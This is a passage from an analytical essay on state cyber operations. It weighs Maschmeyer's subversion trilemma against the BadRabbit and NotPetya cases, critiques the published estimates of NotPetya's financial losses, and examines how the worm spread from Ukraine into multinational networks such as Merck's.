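Maschmeyer interprets this as a trade of effect for control. The hackers spent twice as long on BadRabbit as on NotPetya, made the damage reversible and replaced automatic spread with a manual click. Few people noticed the attack, and Ukraine's cyberpolice blamed it on criminals. Others had already guessed at the same motive. Rapid7 (2017), a security company writing on the day of the attack, thought the attackers had "learned some lessons" and limited how far the malware could spread outside a victim's network. Elastic's *BadRabbit Technical Analysis* suggested that BadRabbit might have seemed more contained because someone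 had to run the file.

The reading is broadly right, but Maschmeyer overstates it when he writes that BadRabbit did not spread by itself. It needed a click to get into an organisation. Once it was inside, Cisco Talos found, it moved around the network "without user interaction", using stolen passwords, a list of common ones and a leaked exploit that NotPetya had also used. Kaspersky found that it also seemed able to try passwords on machines at pseudo-random addresses. *BACKSWING* (Vengerik, Read and colleagues, 2017), an analysis by the security company FireEye, noted a new option in the malware that switched off both the password theft and the spreading, so the operators had evidently thought about control. Still, most of the restraint came from needing a click to get in. A large company whose employee clicked could expect much the same disruption as a NotPetya victim, with a better chance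 of recovering its files.

### Why were most of the victims Russian?

Maschmeyer himself finds it curious that 65% of the victims were in Russia and 12.2% in Ukraine. Both figures come from WeLiveSecurity and are shares of ESET's detections of the installer, so they measure exposure more than damage. The split also roughly matches where the trapped websites were. Infosecurity Magazine put Russia's share of victims at 86%, while FireEye, which had different customers, blocked infection attempts mainly in Germany, Japan and the United States.

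By any count, an operation supposedly aimed at Ukraine mostly exposed people in other countries. Infosecurity Magazine thought this made a Kremlin-linked group an unlikely culprit, unless the Russian victims were not the intended targets. ESET's analysts said the big Ukrainian victims were all hit at the same time, so it was "possible" that the group was already inside their networks and used the websites as a decoy. Maschmeyer cites this as something the forensic evidence shows, a firmer claim than ESET made.

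If the decoy explanation is correct, the operators did control the attack and chose to encrypt many Russians' computers for cover. If it is wrong, they had less control than his table implies. They had the means to be more selective, since Vengerik and colleagues list more than a dozen Ukrainian sites that carried the same profiling script. Either way, the attack spilled over to people other than the target. The spillover was small, but the operators' control seems to have done little to prevent it, since operators can control an attack without caring whom it hits.

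### What the five cases can support

The table's measurements, starting with speed, are less certain than they look. BadRabbit's twelve months run from September 2016, when the attackers began compromising the websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company RiskIQ thought the attackers might first have meant those sites for other malware. That date is also three months before NotPetya's own starting date, although BadRabbit is a modified version of NotPetya. If the attackers began modifying NotPetya only after its release, they had four months at most, and BadRabbit was both quicker and better controlled. BadRabbit would then support a trade-off between control and scale, but not between control and speed.

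The grid attacks raise the same difficulty. The 31 months counted for the second attack include the 19 counted for the first, because both counts start in May 2014. Counted from the first blackout, the second attack took twelve months, so the more dangerous weapon took less time, which is the opposite of what the trilemma implies. The hackers surely carried over what they had learned from the first attack, which could justify the earlier start date. But NotPetya's makers also carried over earlier tools and experience, and the count for NotPetya starts afresh.

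Control is even harder to assess, because Maschmeyer infers it partly from outcomes. Ukrainian engineers undid the 2015 blackout because their old equipment still had manual switches. Maschmeyer treats this as weak control by the attackers, but it could equally reflect good preparation by the defenders. Some of NotPetya's collateral damage may have been intended, if Steinberg and colleagues are right that Russia wanted to punish foreign companies in Ukraine. Maschmeyer replies that there is little tangible evidence for any of the many messages people have read into these attacks.

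All five cases are operations by one country's military intelligence in one conflict, and four are by the same group. Studying a capable attacker on familiar ground is a fair way to test whether skill overcomes the trilemma, but a poor way to learn how often operations cause spillover, since this attacker cared less than most about bystanders. Maschmeyer also concedes that none of the cases shows what happens when operators raise speed alone, and he calls for quantitative work on a larger set.

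The cases illustrate the mechanism more than they prove it. The mechanism is still persuasive without the table, because learning how a system works takes time and nobody can study half a million computers in six months.

### Healey's objections

Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University and a former White House official, replied in July 2022 with *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*. Healey (2022) accepts the trade-offs but doubts that subversion has much to do with them. He had made a similar point in 2013, when he wrote that attacks so far had been either widespread but brief or lasting but narrow. Vladimir Levin, who hacked Citibank in 1994 to steal $10 million, faced the same trade-offs, as did the American bomber commanders who planned raids on Germany in the Second World War. Finding the trade-offs in a cyber operation therefore does not prove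 that the operation was subversive.

This objection helps the argument about spillover, because if the constraint applies to anyone who attacks at a distance, it should apply to criminals and to intelligence services other than the GRU.

Healey would also add secrecy as a fourth variable, which operators can trade against the others. The Russian spies behind SolarWinds gave up speed to stay hidden. The Chinese teams that broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers made little effort to stay hidden and gained speed and reach. NotPetya's operators needed secrecy only until launch.

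Healey's most important argument is that researchers who study attacks one target at a time miss most of the usefulness of cyber operations, which lies in what he calls one-to-multitude attacks, where a single operation reaches thousands of organisations. The SolarWinds operation gave its operators access to 18,000 organisations, of which they exploited a little over a hundred. Worms can reach thousands without going through a supplier, because most computers share the same flaws and the attacker hardly needs to know anything about each one. Healey observes that the two most successful operations in Maschmeyer's work, NotPetya and the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, were both one-to-multitude attacks.

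They were also the two that most conspicuously harmed bystanders, because operators who can skip studying each victim can hardly foresee whom the attack will hurt. Healey and Maschmeyer disagree about how much states can gain from large operations, but neither claims that operators can keep a large, destructive one under control. SolarWinds is not a counterexample, since its operators were spying rather than trying to cause destruction.

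### The invasion, and faster tools

Healey suspected that the theory looked stronger than it was because it had been tested in peacetime, and that states under real pressure would take more risks. Two days earlier, Maschmeyer (2022) had argued in *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* that Russia's full-scale invasion was already showing the opposite. Moscow had few reasons left to hold back, yet most of its cyber activity was quick to prepare and had little effect. This looks like the missing case in which only speed increased, although he did not measure it as he had measured the five other cases. In its one serious attempt on the power grid, Sandworm reused its 2016 code with too little preparation, and the defenders found it before it had any effect.

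Before the invasion, he and Nadiya Kostyuk, another scholar of cyber conflict, predicted that the main risk would be collateral damage from a loss of control. The Viasat attack then cut operators across Europe off from their wind turbines. A forecast is stronger evidence than a pattern found afterwards, but this one was loose, and Viasat is a single case.

Artificial intelligence might change this trade-off by shortening preparation. In 2021 Maschmeyer expected that it could give attackers more control over large operations by helping them map networks and direct their malware, but that it would also help defenders detect attacks. Healey thought Maschmeyer dismissed AI too quickly, since new technology has often favoured attackers and only the richest few organisations could afford the best defences. Both were guessing before the current generation of AI systems existed.

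The trilemma holds "all else equal", and better tools can change those other conditions. A tool for testing code, for example, might have caught the wrong addresses in Kyiv in 2016. Much depends on how an operator uses the time saved. One who spends it studying the target could get the same effect with more control, while one who simply launches sooner, or at more targets, loses control as NotPetya's operators did. Easier preparation may also let less patient services try operations that used to take years, and those services are more likely to skip studying the target.

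### Where to expect spillover

Only one of Maschmeyer's four signs of lost control, collateral damage, concerns people outside the target. In 2014, 2015 and 2016 the attackers lost control because their attacks had little effect, which harmed nobody else. Operators who push for both speed and intensity should therefore expect an attack either to fail or to spread damage too widely, and they cannot be sure in advance which will happen. An attack on a single system tends to fail, while one that copies itself across many networks and destroys what it finds is more likely to spread damage too widely.

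Fast, large operations are therefore the most likely to spill over, especially when the malware spreads by itself and does permanent damage. A sound mechanism and two clear examples, NotPetya and Viasat, support a strong expectation of spillover, but they are far too little evidence to estimate how often it happens. Slow operations can spill over too, as Stuxnet did when it spread beyond Iran.

This is a problem for the version of the containment claim that concerns intended effects, because operators with less time can know less about the effects they will cause. Maschmeyer concludes that in urgent crises cyber operations are mostly too slow, too weak or too volatile to help. If a government goes ahead anyway, with days or weeks to prepare and wanting to hit many targets at once, its operation will be volatile.

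## The ten-billion-dollar estimate and the argument that the losses were small

One version of the containment claim is that any harm beyond the target is small. Judging it requires a total for the losses and something to compare that total with. Most accounts of NotPetya put its cost at $10 billion, but this figure is poorly documented. The best-known argument that the losses were small uses it anyway, and adds several doubtful figures.

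### Where the ten billion came from

In February 2018, the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya and said the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia, and the Americas," without giving a total. Government Executive reprinted the statement in *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*. The $10 billion figure appeared that August in a Wired article by Andy Greenberg, who presented it as a White House assessment.

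Nobody seems to have published a method for the ten-billion-dollar estimate. It is unclear which companies it covered, whether it included their customers, and whether it counted lost sales or lost profits. The White House Council of Economic Advisers published *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* in February 2018, but its headline estimate of $57 billion to $109 billion is for all malicious cyber activity against the American economy in 2016, the year before NotPetya.

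Repetition has since made the figure look firmer. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a study of the Maersk case from a U.S. national laboratory, gives "an estimated $10 billion in damages." Tom Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected 93 published estimates for 24 large cyber incidents and judged the White House's the most credible for NotPetya. He also says that such estimates often come without a method or sources, and that this one became standard partly because popular media used it. Another NotPetya estimate, $8 billion, began as an off-the-cuff remark he made at an insurance workshop in 2023.

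An older estimate of $8 billion has a different origin. The day after the attack, Reuters (2017) reported it as the work of Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers. It covered both NotPetya and WannaCry, the worm of the previous month, so it is of little use for measuring the cost of NotPetya alone. Within weeks Cyence had a separate estimate of $850 million for NotPetya, which Fortune (2017) reported in August. NDTV also reported it, alongside a Cyence figure of $8 billion for WannaCry alone. Johansmeyer credits Cyence with an estimate of $4 billion for WannaCry. These figures cannot all be right, and the two for WannaCry differ by more than the $850 million estimated for NotPetya.

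Others added up the losses that companies had disclosed. The security company Cybereason reached $592.5 million and then, after FedEx announced a $300 million loss in September, $892.5 million. Cybereason's *NotPetya's fiscal impact revised* describes the total as lost revenue, although the FedEx figure was for lost earnings. Robert Knake's *Year in Review*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, put the tally at $1.2 billion by the end of the year. Knake expected the real costs to be much higher, particularly for businesses in countries on Russia's periphery.

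The estimates of NotPetya's losses were less than $1 billion from a model, a little more from a running tally, and $10 billion from a government assessment. The company figures alone will show that losses reached billions of dollars, but nobody outside the U.S. government can check the $10 billion figure.

### What the companies reported

The best collection of company figures is in *Pirates without Borders* (2020), by the Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva. They searched companies' filings with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and checked more than 4,500 newspaper articles by hand. They left out firms in Ukraine and Russia, private companies, hospitals and government agencies, and ended up with eight large listed firms.

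The table separates lost sales, repair costs and insurance claims, which writers often add together. The first three columns of figures come from the study. A dash means the study gives no separate figure.

| Company | Total reported cost | Lost sales | Repair and other costs | Insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670m | in total | in total | $1.4bn property, $275m cyber |
| FedEx (TNT Express) | $400m | in total | in total | – |
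| Maersk | $300m | in total | in total | – |
| Mondelez | $180m | about $96m | $84m | $100m |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117m | – | – | – |
| Nuance | $92m | $68m | $24m | – |
| Beiersdorf | $43m | – | – | – |
| WPP | $15m | – | – | – |
| Saint-Gobain | – | – | – | – |

The eight totals add up to $1.8 billion. Merck and FedEx account for almost 60% of that, and adding Maersk brings the share to three quarters. Saint-Gobain, the French building-materials company, was also a large victim, but the economists could not trace its customers because its supply-chain data began after the attack.

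These totals mix different kinds of loss. When a company loses a sale, it also saves the cost of making and delivering the product, so lost sales overstate lost profit. Some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf, the German skincare company, reported that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next, which is close to the whole $43 million in the table. But the first announcements left out some damage that came later. FedEx's figure rose from $300 million for one quarter to $400 million, and SecurityWeek reported that TNT might never recover some of its business data.

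The U.S. Department of Justice's figures allow a partial check of the economists' estimates. The department put the losses of three victims, Heritage Valley, TNT and a large American drug maker that is evidently Merck, at nearly $1 billion. Heritage Valley lost a little over $2 million, so almost all of the total fell on the other two. The economists' figures for those two add up to $1.07 billion, which agrees reasonably well, although both sources probably drew on the same companies' accounts.

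Merck's insurance claims totaled roughly $1.7 billion, two and a half times the cost it reported for 2017. A claim is the amount a policyholder thinks its insurers owe, and it may include costs from later years. The claims and the reported cost cover much of the same damage, so adding them counts that damage twice.

Both Merck and Mondelez had to sue their insurers. Mondelez, the food company that owns Cadbury, claimed $100 million from Zurich under a property policy. Zurich refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and they settled during the trial in 2022. Merck's insurers used a similar clause against its property claim of about $1.4 billion. A New Jersey judge ruled in December 2021 that the clause applied only to traditional warfare, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before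 the state's supreme court heard the case. The parties did not disclose the terms, so the public does not know how much of the loss the insurers bore. The dispute also shows that attributing an attack to a state can hurt its victims, because the insurers' defence depended on the Russian state having carried out the attack.

### What the customers lost

A company that depended on Maersk or Merck could lose money even if it had no infected computers and did no business in Ukraine. These customer losses, like the infected firm's direct losses, are spillover when the infected firm was not the target. The tallies above count only direct losses, and Crosignani and colleagues set out to measure customer losses.

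They used a database of supply relationships between large companies to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight infected firms. To estimate how those companies would have fared without NotPetya, they compared each one with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no link to the eight, where similar size meant the same quarter of the size distribution. Their example is two American makers of medical equipment. Firm A ships with Maersk. Firm B ships with Evergreen Marine, which in the example escaped the attack because its subsidiary was in Greece rather than Ukraine. Firm B's results indicate roughly what Firm A's would have been without the attack.

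The method is called difference-in-differences. The outcome is operating profit, meaning earnings before interest and taxes, as a share of the company's assets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B's ratio went from 5.0% before the attack to 5.1% afterwards, while A's went from 5.0% to 3.8%. The estimated effect is A's change minus B's, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. The study does this for 15,781 firms at once, over the years 2014 to 2018, with an equation that in simplified form reads:

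profit ratio = β × (affected firm, after the attack) + firm effect + effect of peer group and year + error

The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the effect for each peer group and year removes anything that happened to all similar companies in that year. β is then the extra change among affected firms.

The estimated effect on customers, β, was −1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the median firm's profit ratio. It hardly changed when the economists compared affected customers only with other firms that bought from the infected firms' industries, which would remove the effect of, for example, a general shipping problem. The two groups' profit ratios had moved together before 2017. Customers with one to four suppliers in the infected firm's industry lost 2.9 percentage points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss, as one would expect if the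 losses came from being unable to replace a supplier.

The study found no statistically significant losses among the infected firms' suppliers or their customers' customers. Affected customers drew down their cash and borrowed more from banks at higher interest rates, but the study detected no cuts to their jobs or investment. Within six months they had 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the relevant industries than comparable firms, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the infected supplier.

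All this makes a good case that customers suffered, but the estimated size of the effect is less convincing. Most of the infected firms were out of action for three or four weeks, yet the study finds an average loss across 2017 and 2018 of about a quarter of a typical year's profit ratio. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.5.

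### From percentage points to dollars

The dollar figure has changed between versions. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reported a customer loss of $15 billion when the first draft appeared in July 2020. The July 2021 revision gives $7.3 billion, which it describes as conservative. It compares this with the $1.8 billion of direct loss and concludes that the supply chain amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. The summary of the journal version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), keeps the fourfold amplification but gives no dollar total.

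According to a footnote in the 2021 version, the $7.3 billion comes from β and three statistics for each size group: the number of firms, their average assets and their average profit ratio. The calculation can be repeated from the study's own table. About 215 affected customers have complete enough accounts, and their combined operating profit is roughly $558 billion a year, 1.3% of which is $7.3 billion.

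The economists appear to have made this calculation, since it reproduces their answer. But β is measured in percentage points of the ratio of profit to assets, so an effect of 1.3 points means 1.3% of assets, not 1.3% of profit. The same customers had combined assets of about $9.1 trillion, and 1.3% of that would be $118 billion a year, far more than anyone believes NotPetya cost. The equation gives a customer with $600 million in assets the same weight as one with $136 billion, so the average effect may come mostly from smaller firms, and multiplying it by the assets of the largest firms produces an implausible total.

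The $7.3 billion figure therefore comes from reading β in the wrong unit, unless the economists took a step that the footnote leaves out. The literal reading gives an answer that is certainly too large. The fourfold amplification is $7.3 billion divided by $1.8 billion, so it has the same weakness. It is also a loss of profit divided by a sum that includes lost sales.

The two figures add up to $9.1 billion, close to the White House estimate, but the match is probably a coincidence given how the customer figure seems to have come about. The White House assessment also predates the study by two years, and nothing public shows that it counted customers' losses. The study does support the more modest conclusion that the harm spread to companies the malware never infected, and that the direct losses in the table understate the total by an unknown amount.

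### Johansmeyer's case that the losses were small

Johansmeyer, by contrast, thinks writers have exaggerated NotPetya because it was recent and its victims were famous. He is a doctoral researcher at Kent and a reinsurance broker in Bermuda, which means he arranges insurance for insurers. For seven years he ran PCS, a service that tallies insured losses from catastrophes, and he knows the loss data better than most writers on cyber conflict. His trade does better if cyber catastrophes look insurable, which is a reason to check his figures, and he publishes enough of them for readers to do so.

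He argues that the money was small beside the economies that lost it. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative he traces $4.9 billion of the $10 billion to particular victims:

- up to $560 million to Ukraine;
- $1.7 billion to Merck, from its insurance;
- $1.3 billion to Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others;
- $300 million to Maersk;
- $1 billion to FedEx.

Many other companies named as victims published no figure for their losses. He assumes these losses were minimal, because a large listed company with a serious loss would probably have had to disclose it.

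In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer uses a threshold from three scholars of cyber insurance, Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco, who treat a cyber loss as significant for a country once it reaches between 0.2% and 2% of GDP. By that test, he finds that NotPetya may have been significant in Ukraine and nowhere else. He also ranks it below average among the cyber catastrophes he has listed, and calculates that NotPetya and WannaCry together cost about a fifth as much as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

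His most original estimate is of the harm Russia did to itself, which nobody had tried to measure. It has four steps:

1. Maersk lost about 1% of its 2017 revenue, and Merck about 0.65% if its insurance is taken into account.
2. Applied to Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, those rates give a combined loss of $880 million to $1.4 billion.
3. Both companies kept operating, so the real loss must have been a fraction of this. He takes 20% of the lower end, about $180 million.
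4. Merck, Maersk, Saint-Gobain and FedEx make up 73.5% of the traceable total. If Rosneft and Sberbank had the same share of Russia's losses, the whole country lost $245 million.

This is about 0.016% of Russia's GDP. When he triples it to test the result, it is still below 0.05%. He concludes that spillover onto the attacker is too small to change a government's calculations, and that it is time to revisit the taboo on offensive cyber operations.

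### Checking his inputs

Two of the largest items in the tally differ from what the companies reported. Johansmeyer counts a $1 billion loss for FedEx, which reported $400 million. He counts $1.7 billion for Merck, based on its insurance, while Merck put its cost for 2017 at $670 million. Using the companies' own figures lowers the traceable total from $4.9 billion to about $3.3 billion.

These corrections help his main argument by reducing the known losses, but they weaken the $10 billion estimate more, because two thirds of it now has no identified victim. He assumes that the victims without published figures lost little. If so, the true total is much closer to $3 billion or $5 billion, and he should stop using $10 billion as the worldwide effect. If $10 billion is right, his assumption is wrong, because most of the loss fell on those victims.

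The estimate for Ukraine is often cited but poorly supported. In his work on the subversive trilemma, Maschmeyer took the figure of 0.5% of GDP from the Ukrainian news site hromadske, which took it from an Associated Press article that Johansmeyer could not find. In that article, Ukraine's finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, apparently offered 0.5% as the "boldest assumption." Johansmeyer, who traced the figure, is right that it is an upper guess. His lower bound of about $200 million is no better supported, because it assumes that the loss exceeded 0.2% of GDP. Whether the attack passed the threshold in Ukraine therefore depends on one minister's early remark. A loss of 0.5% would clearly have passed it, and would equal a little under two days of national output.

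Several steps in the Russian estimate are shaky:

- The 0.65% for Merck uses a disclosed impact of $260 million, which Johansmeyer presumes is net of insurance. On the $670 million the rate would be 1.7%.
- He admits that any choice of fraction in the third step would seem arbitrary.
- The $3.6 billion behind the 73.5% had appeared earlier in his article as the sum for Ukraine, Merck and the group that includes Saint-Gobain, without Maersk or FedEx. It fits the four companies he names only if Saint-Gobain lost about $600 million, a figure he never gives.
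- His count of Russian victims starts from 80 companies in Russia and Ukraine that the security firm Group-IB identified. That is probably far below the true number, since firms all over Ukraine used M.E.Doc.

Even so, his conclusion about Russia holds. The threshold of 0.2% of GDP is over $3.1 billion, and Russia reportedly lost $1.85 billion to all cyber attacks in 2017, including WannaCry and BadRabbit. No reasonable correction to his method would put Russia's losses from NotPetya alone above the threshold. The estimate should be treated as an order of magnitude, probably hundreds of millions of dollars.

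He also argues that the stock market did not react and that victims outside the conflict made no meaningful public response, which he takes as a sign that the harm was slight. The record does not bear out either point. Crosignani and colleagues found that the share prices of the eight infected firms fell by about 5% on average around the day each disclosed its damage. He may mean the market as a whole, but those firms' shareholders still lost money. The United States later indicted GRU officers, and the European Union sanctioned their unit. That response was arguably weak, but governments have many reasons besides small losses for restraint towards a nuclear power.

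### Ukraine's share

Johansmeyer observes that most of the damage happened outside the country the attack was aimed at. The numbers behind this look contradictory at first.

ESET detected most of the infections in Ukraine. Johansmeyer cites 75%, while TRT World reported 80% at the time, with Italy next at about 10%. Ukraine's estimated loss was at most $560 million of $10 billion:

560 ÷ 10,000 = 5.6%

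Ukraine had at least three quarters of the detected infections but less than 6% of the unverified $10 billion loss estimate. Its share rises to 11% of the $4.9 billion that Johansmeyer can trace, and to 17% of the corrected total of $3.3 billion. On any of these totals, Ukraine's share of the losses is far below its share of the infections. Axios mistakenly reported in 2018, citing ESET, that the malware did 80% of its damage in Ukraine.

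ESET counted detections among its own customers, so each infected machine counts once, whether it belonged to a village accountant or a container port. The loss figure instead measures money, mostly as reported by listed companies, and a computer at a multinational supports far more revenue than one at a small Ukrainian firm. Maersk's $300 million comes to about $6,000 for each PC and server it reinstalled, and Merck's $670 million comes to nearly $18,000 for each one it reportedly lost. If NotPetya disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine, as the expert Maschmeyer interviewed estimated, then $560 million is about $1,100 for each.

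Prices and incomes explain part of that difference. Ukraine's GDP was only about $112 billion in 2017, slightly more than Rosneft's revenue of $106 billion, so almost any harm there looks small in dollars. Reporting rules explain another part, because an accountancy firm in Kharkiv doesn't have to tell investors about a serious loss as a listed American company does. The $560 million is a guess for a whole country, while the foreign losses come from accounts that auditors check, so the comparison probably understates Ukraine's share.

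Infections support the containment claim better than financial losses do. Most of the infected machines were in Ukraine, the country the attack was aimed at, but most of the losses fell elsewhere. This is true even without the $10 billion estimate, since the $1.8 billion that eight foreign companies reported is already more than three times the highest estimate for Ukraine. Some of those companies had offices in Ukraine, which the GRU may have regarded as legitimate targets. It is much harder to argue that the GRU was aiming at Merck's vaccine production in Pennsylvania or TNT's deliveries across Europe, where much of the loss arose.

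### Small for an economy, large for a victim

A threshold based on GDP spreads the loss over everyone in a country, including the great majority who lost nothing. This makes sense for judging whether a cyber attack can cripple a national economy, and NotPetya suggests that one cannot easily do so. But GDP is the wrong denominator for measuring spillover, because the harm fell on particular bystanders. The American economy absorbed Merck's loss without strain, but Merck still had to borrow the country's whole emergency stock of a vaccine.

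Cyber losses are usually concentrated in a few extreme cases. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, includes a set of 921 incidents with a median cost of $250,000, an average of $7.8 million and a maximum of $750 million. The agency warns that extreme cases make such averages misleading. It also found that cyber incidents generally cost companies much less than other operational failures, such as fraud and faulty products, which supports Johansmeyer's view of the typical case. But NotPetya was an extreme case, even by Johansmeyer's own figures. He puts Ukraine's losses from all cyber attacks between 2013 and 2020 at about $720 million, of which NotPetya accounts for up to $560 million, or about 78%.

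How much harm went unreported is unknown. The SEC's disclosure rules apply only to listed companies, and only to losses that matter to investors. A company the size of Deutsche Post, which the malware also reportedly reached, could lose several million dollars without mentioning it. Knake noted that many multinationals had offices in Ukraine but few reported serious damage. He wrote that either their defences had worked or "they have really good lawyers" who had decided that the loss was too small to report. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote that firms are reluctant to report bad news, and that counting only immediately visible costs may "drastically underestimate" the total. Stolen strategic information and a damaged reputation are harder to price than forensic work and legal fees.

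The White House's total does not justify assuming $5 billion of unrecorded losses to fill the gap. Private firms, public bodies and Ukrainian businesses certainly had losses that no tally includes. The direct loss worldwide could reasonably be anywhere from about $3 billion to several times that, and the published evidence does not narrow the range.

Some of the harm would not appear even in complete accounts. Dmytro Shymkiv, then deputy head of Ukraine's presidential administration, said that supermarkets had stopped working and that people could not buy groceries or withdraw money. Most of them probably made the same purchases a few days later, so the disruption would barely affect GDP. The Pennsylvania hospital operator Heritage Valley lost $2 million, about 0.1% of the losses in the table above, but that figure leaves out how the week-long outage affected its patients. The Department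 of Justice called the financial losses "only part of the harm" and used Heritage Valley as a leading example, although two other victims in the case had lost hundreds of times as much money.

Johansmeyer is right that NotPetya did not seriously damage any economy except perhaps Ukraine's, so the $10 billion estimate is not proof of economic catastrophe. But that does not establish the small-harm version of the containment claim, which is about harm to bystanders. The eight companies in the table lost $1.8 billion between them. Losing hundreds of millions of dollars, or the use of surgery systems for a week, is not a small harm to a bystander, even one in a rich country.

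Johansmeyer's finding about Russia also poses a problem for the containment view, whose defenders expect states to limit their operations partly out of fear that the damage will come back to them. If Russia's own losses from the worst case on record were as small as he estimates, that fear gives an attacker little reason to hold back. Johansmeyer presents the small losses as a reason to worry less about using cyber operations, but they are equally a reason to expect the next operator to be no more careful than the GRU was.

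## Whether the operators could have kept the attack inside Ukraine

Analysts have used NotPetya's code and the logs from M.E.Doc's server to work out how the malware left Ukraine and which precautions the operators skipped, though the operators' reasons are still a matter of inference. The code and logs are better evidence than the size of the losses, which does not show whether the GRU wanted the losses, expected them or was surprised by them.

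### How it crossed borders

NotPetya infected its first computer in a company through the M.E.Doc update, then spread mainly with stolen passwords. It ran a tool much like Mimikatz, which extracts Windows logins from a computer's memory, and used those logins to start copies of itself on other machines through ordinary administration tools. According to Microsoft, this worked so well because people often log in with administrator rights and stay logged in on several computers, so a password taken from one machine usually opens others.

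Where passwords failed, NotPetya used EternalBlue and EternalRomance, which exploit flaws in Windows file sharing. EternalBlue came from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked both. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, so an updated computer could resist the exploits, but it would still accept a valid password. Roel Schouwenberg, a security researcher writing for Vice, thinks the password tools caused most of the spread and that NotPetya would have been about as successful without EternalBlue.

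How far NotPetya could spread depended on where it searched for new victims, and it searched only the networks that an infected machine belonged to. WannaCry, a month earlier, had searched the whole internet. ESET's *TeleBots are back* (2017), published three days after the attack, reported that NotPetya used EternalBlue only against addresses inside the local network. Cisco Talos (2017) also found no component for scanning the outside world, though it called its findings preliminary. Microsoft described the search in the most detail. An ordinary PC searched its own block of about 250 addresses. A server could also get a list of the company's other subnets (the smaller networks that make up a large one) and the machines on each from the service that hands out network addresses, then search all of them. All three companies had examined the code and they agreed, so the limit on NotPetya's search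 is one of the firmer facts about it.

But a company's network can cover many countries. Multinationals join their offices through virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that make a distant office part of the internal network. ESET found that the affected companies outside Ukraine had VPN connections to branches or business partners there. Palo Alto Networks (2017) also reported that the malware had crossed national borders inside the networks of international organisations with Ukrainian offices. Partner links would explain the early infections that Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) describes at organisations with no obvious tie to Ukraine. The hospital group Heritage Valley, for example, caught the worm from another infected organisation.

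### Merck's Ukrainian server

Merck's infection is unusually well documented because the company sued its insurers. According to Merck's own investigation, quoted in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), Merck kept a server in Ukraine that ran M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government. The server checked for new versions automatically, so it received the altered updates without any action by Merck staff. The updates gave the operators a hidden channel into Merck's systems, which they used to send NotPetya on 27 June.

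Within ninety seconds of the first infection, the worm had reached about 10,000 machines in Merck's global network. It had reached about 20,000 within five minutes, and the eventual total was over 40,000. The worm spread too fast for an administrator to understand the problem and disconnect the Ukrainian office, or for an operator in Moscow to see it reach New Jersey and call it off, so any limit on its spread had to be in place before launch.

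### Precautions the operators could have taken

The back door in M.E.Doc collected EDRPOU numbers, which identify Ukrainian organisations. ESET found that it took every number it could find on a machine, since one accountant may keep the books of several firms. By default it contacted the update server every two minutes, according to Cisco Talos, and it sent the numbers with each request. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the operators redirected those requests to their server in France and received the numbers there. The server that handed out NotPetya therefore had the identity of each company that contacted it, and the operators could have programmed it to answer some companies and ignore others.

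They also knew how to read the numbers. According to the indictment, officers had been studying the numbering system since April 2017. They sometimes used a page on M.E.Doc's server to look up organisations that had downloaded an altered update. They may even have selected particular targets. ESET saw signs that other malware had arrived through M.E.Doc, and speculated that the operators had sent it quietly to high-value networks.

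If the operators had left out the Ukrainian subsidiaries of foreign companies, the worm would have had no direct route into Merck and Maersk. It could still have reached and damaged a foreign company whose network was linked to a Ukrainian supplier's. To prevent that damage, the malware would have had to check where it was before doing any harm.

NotPetya already compared the names of running programs with a short list and changed its behaviour if it found a match. Two matches made it skip the exploits, and a third, which Cisco Talos traced to Kaspersky's antivirus program, made it wipe the first ten sectors of the disk. A check of the computer's language or time zone would have been no harder to write. It would have been crude, since some computers in Kyiv run in English and some neighbouring countries share Ukraine's time zone. But it could have spared most of Merck's machines without much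 reducing the damage in Ukraine.

Stuxnet's designers needed detailed knowledge of one plant to write their check, but a check to keep NotPetya inside Ukraine would have required only a rough idea of what a Ukrainian computer looks like. So the trade-off between scale and control that Maschmeyer describes cannot fully explain NotPetya.

The operators had no way to stop the worm once it was spreading. Researchers had halted WannaCry with a "kill switch" in its code, but Matt Suiche, founder of the security firm Comae Technologies, found no such switch in NotPetya (Redmond Channel Partner, 2017). Cisco Talos found no link between infected machines and a server that could send them commands. The back door could carry commands only to computers running M.E.Doc, which most of the infected machines abroad did not have.

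The operators could stop the supply of new copies, and they did. In M.E.Doc's logs, Cisco Talos found the last traffic to the machine in France at 12:31 GMT. Two minutes later the intruder had restored the update server's original settings, and that evening somebody wiped the French server. Cisco Talos saw no new organisations infected outside the delivery period in its data.

The worm may have stopped spreading so quickly because it disabled the computers it spread from. Infected computers restarted within about an hour, and those whose disks NotPetya had encrypted could not infect others. This limited how long the attack lasted but did little to limit how far it spread, given how fast it crossed Merck's network.

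The operators could therefore have kept most of the harm inside Ukraine at little cost to themselves, though probably not all of it.

### Accident, indifference or punishment

There are three likely reasons why the operators did not keep the attack inside Ukraine. They may have believed the malware would stay there, in which case the harm abroad was an accident. They may have expected it to spread abroad and not cared. Or they may have wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine.

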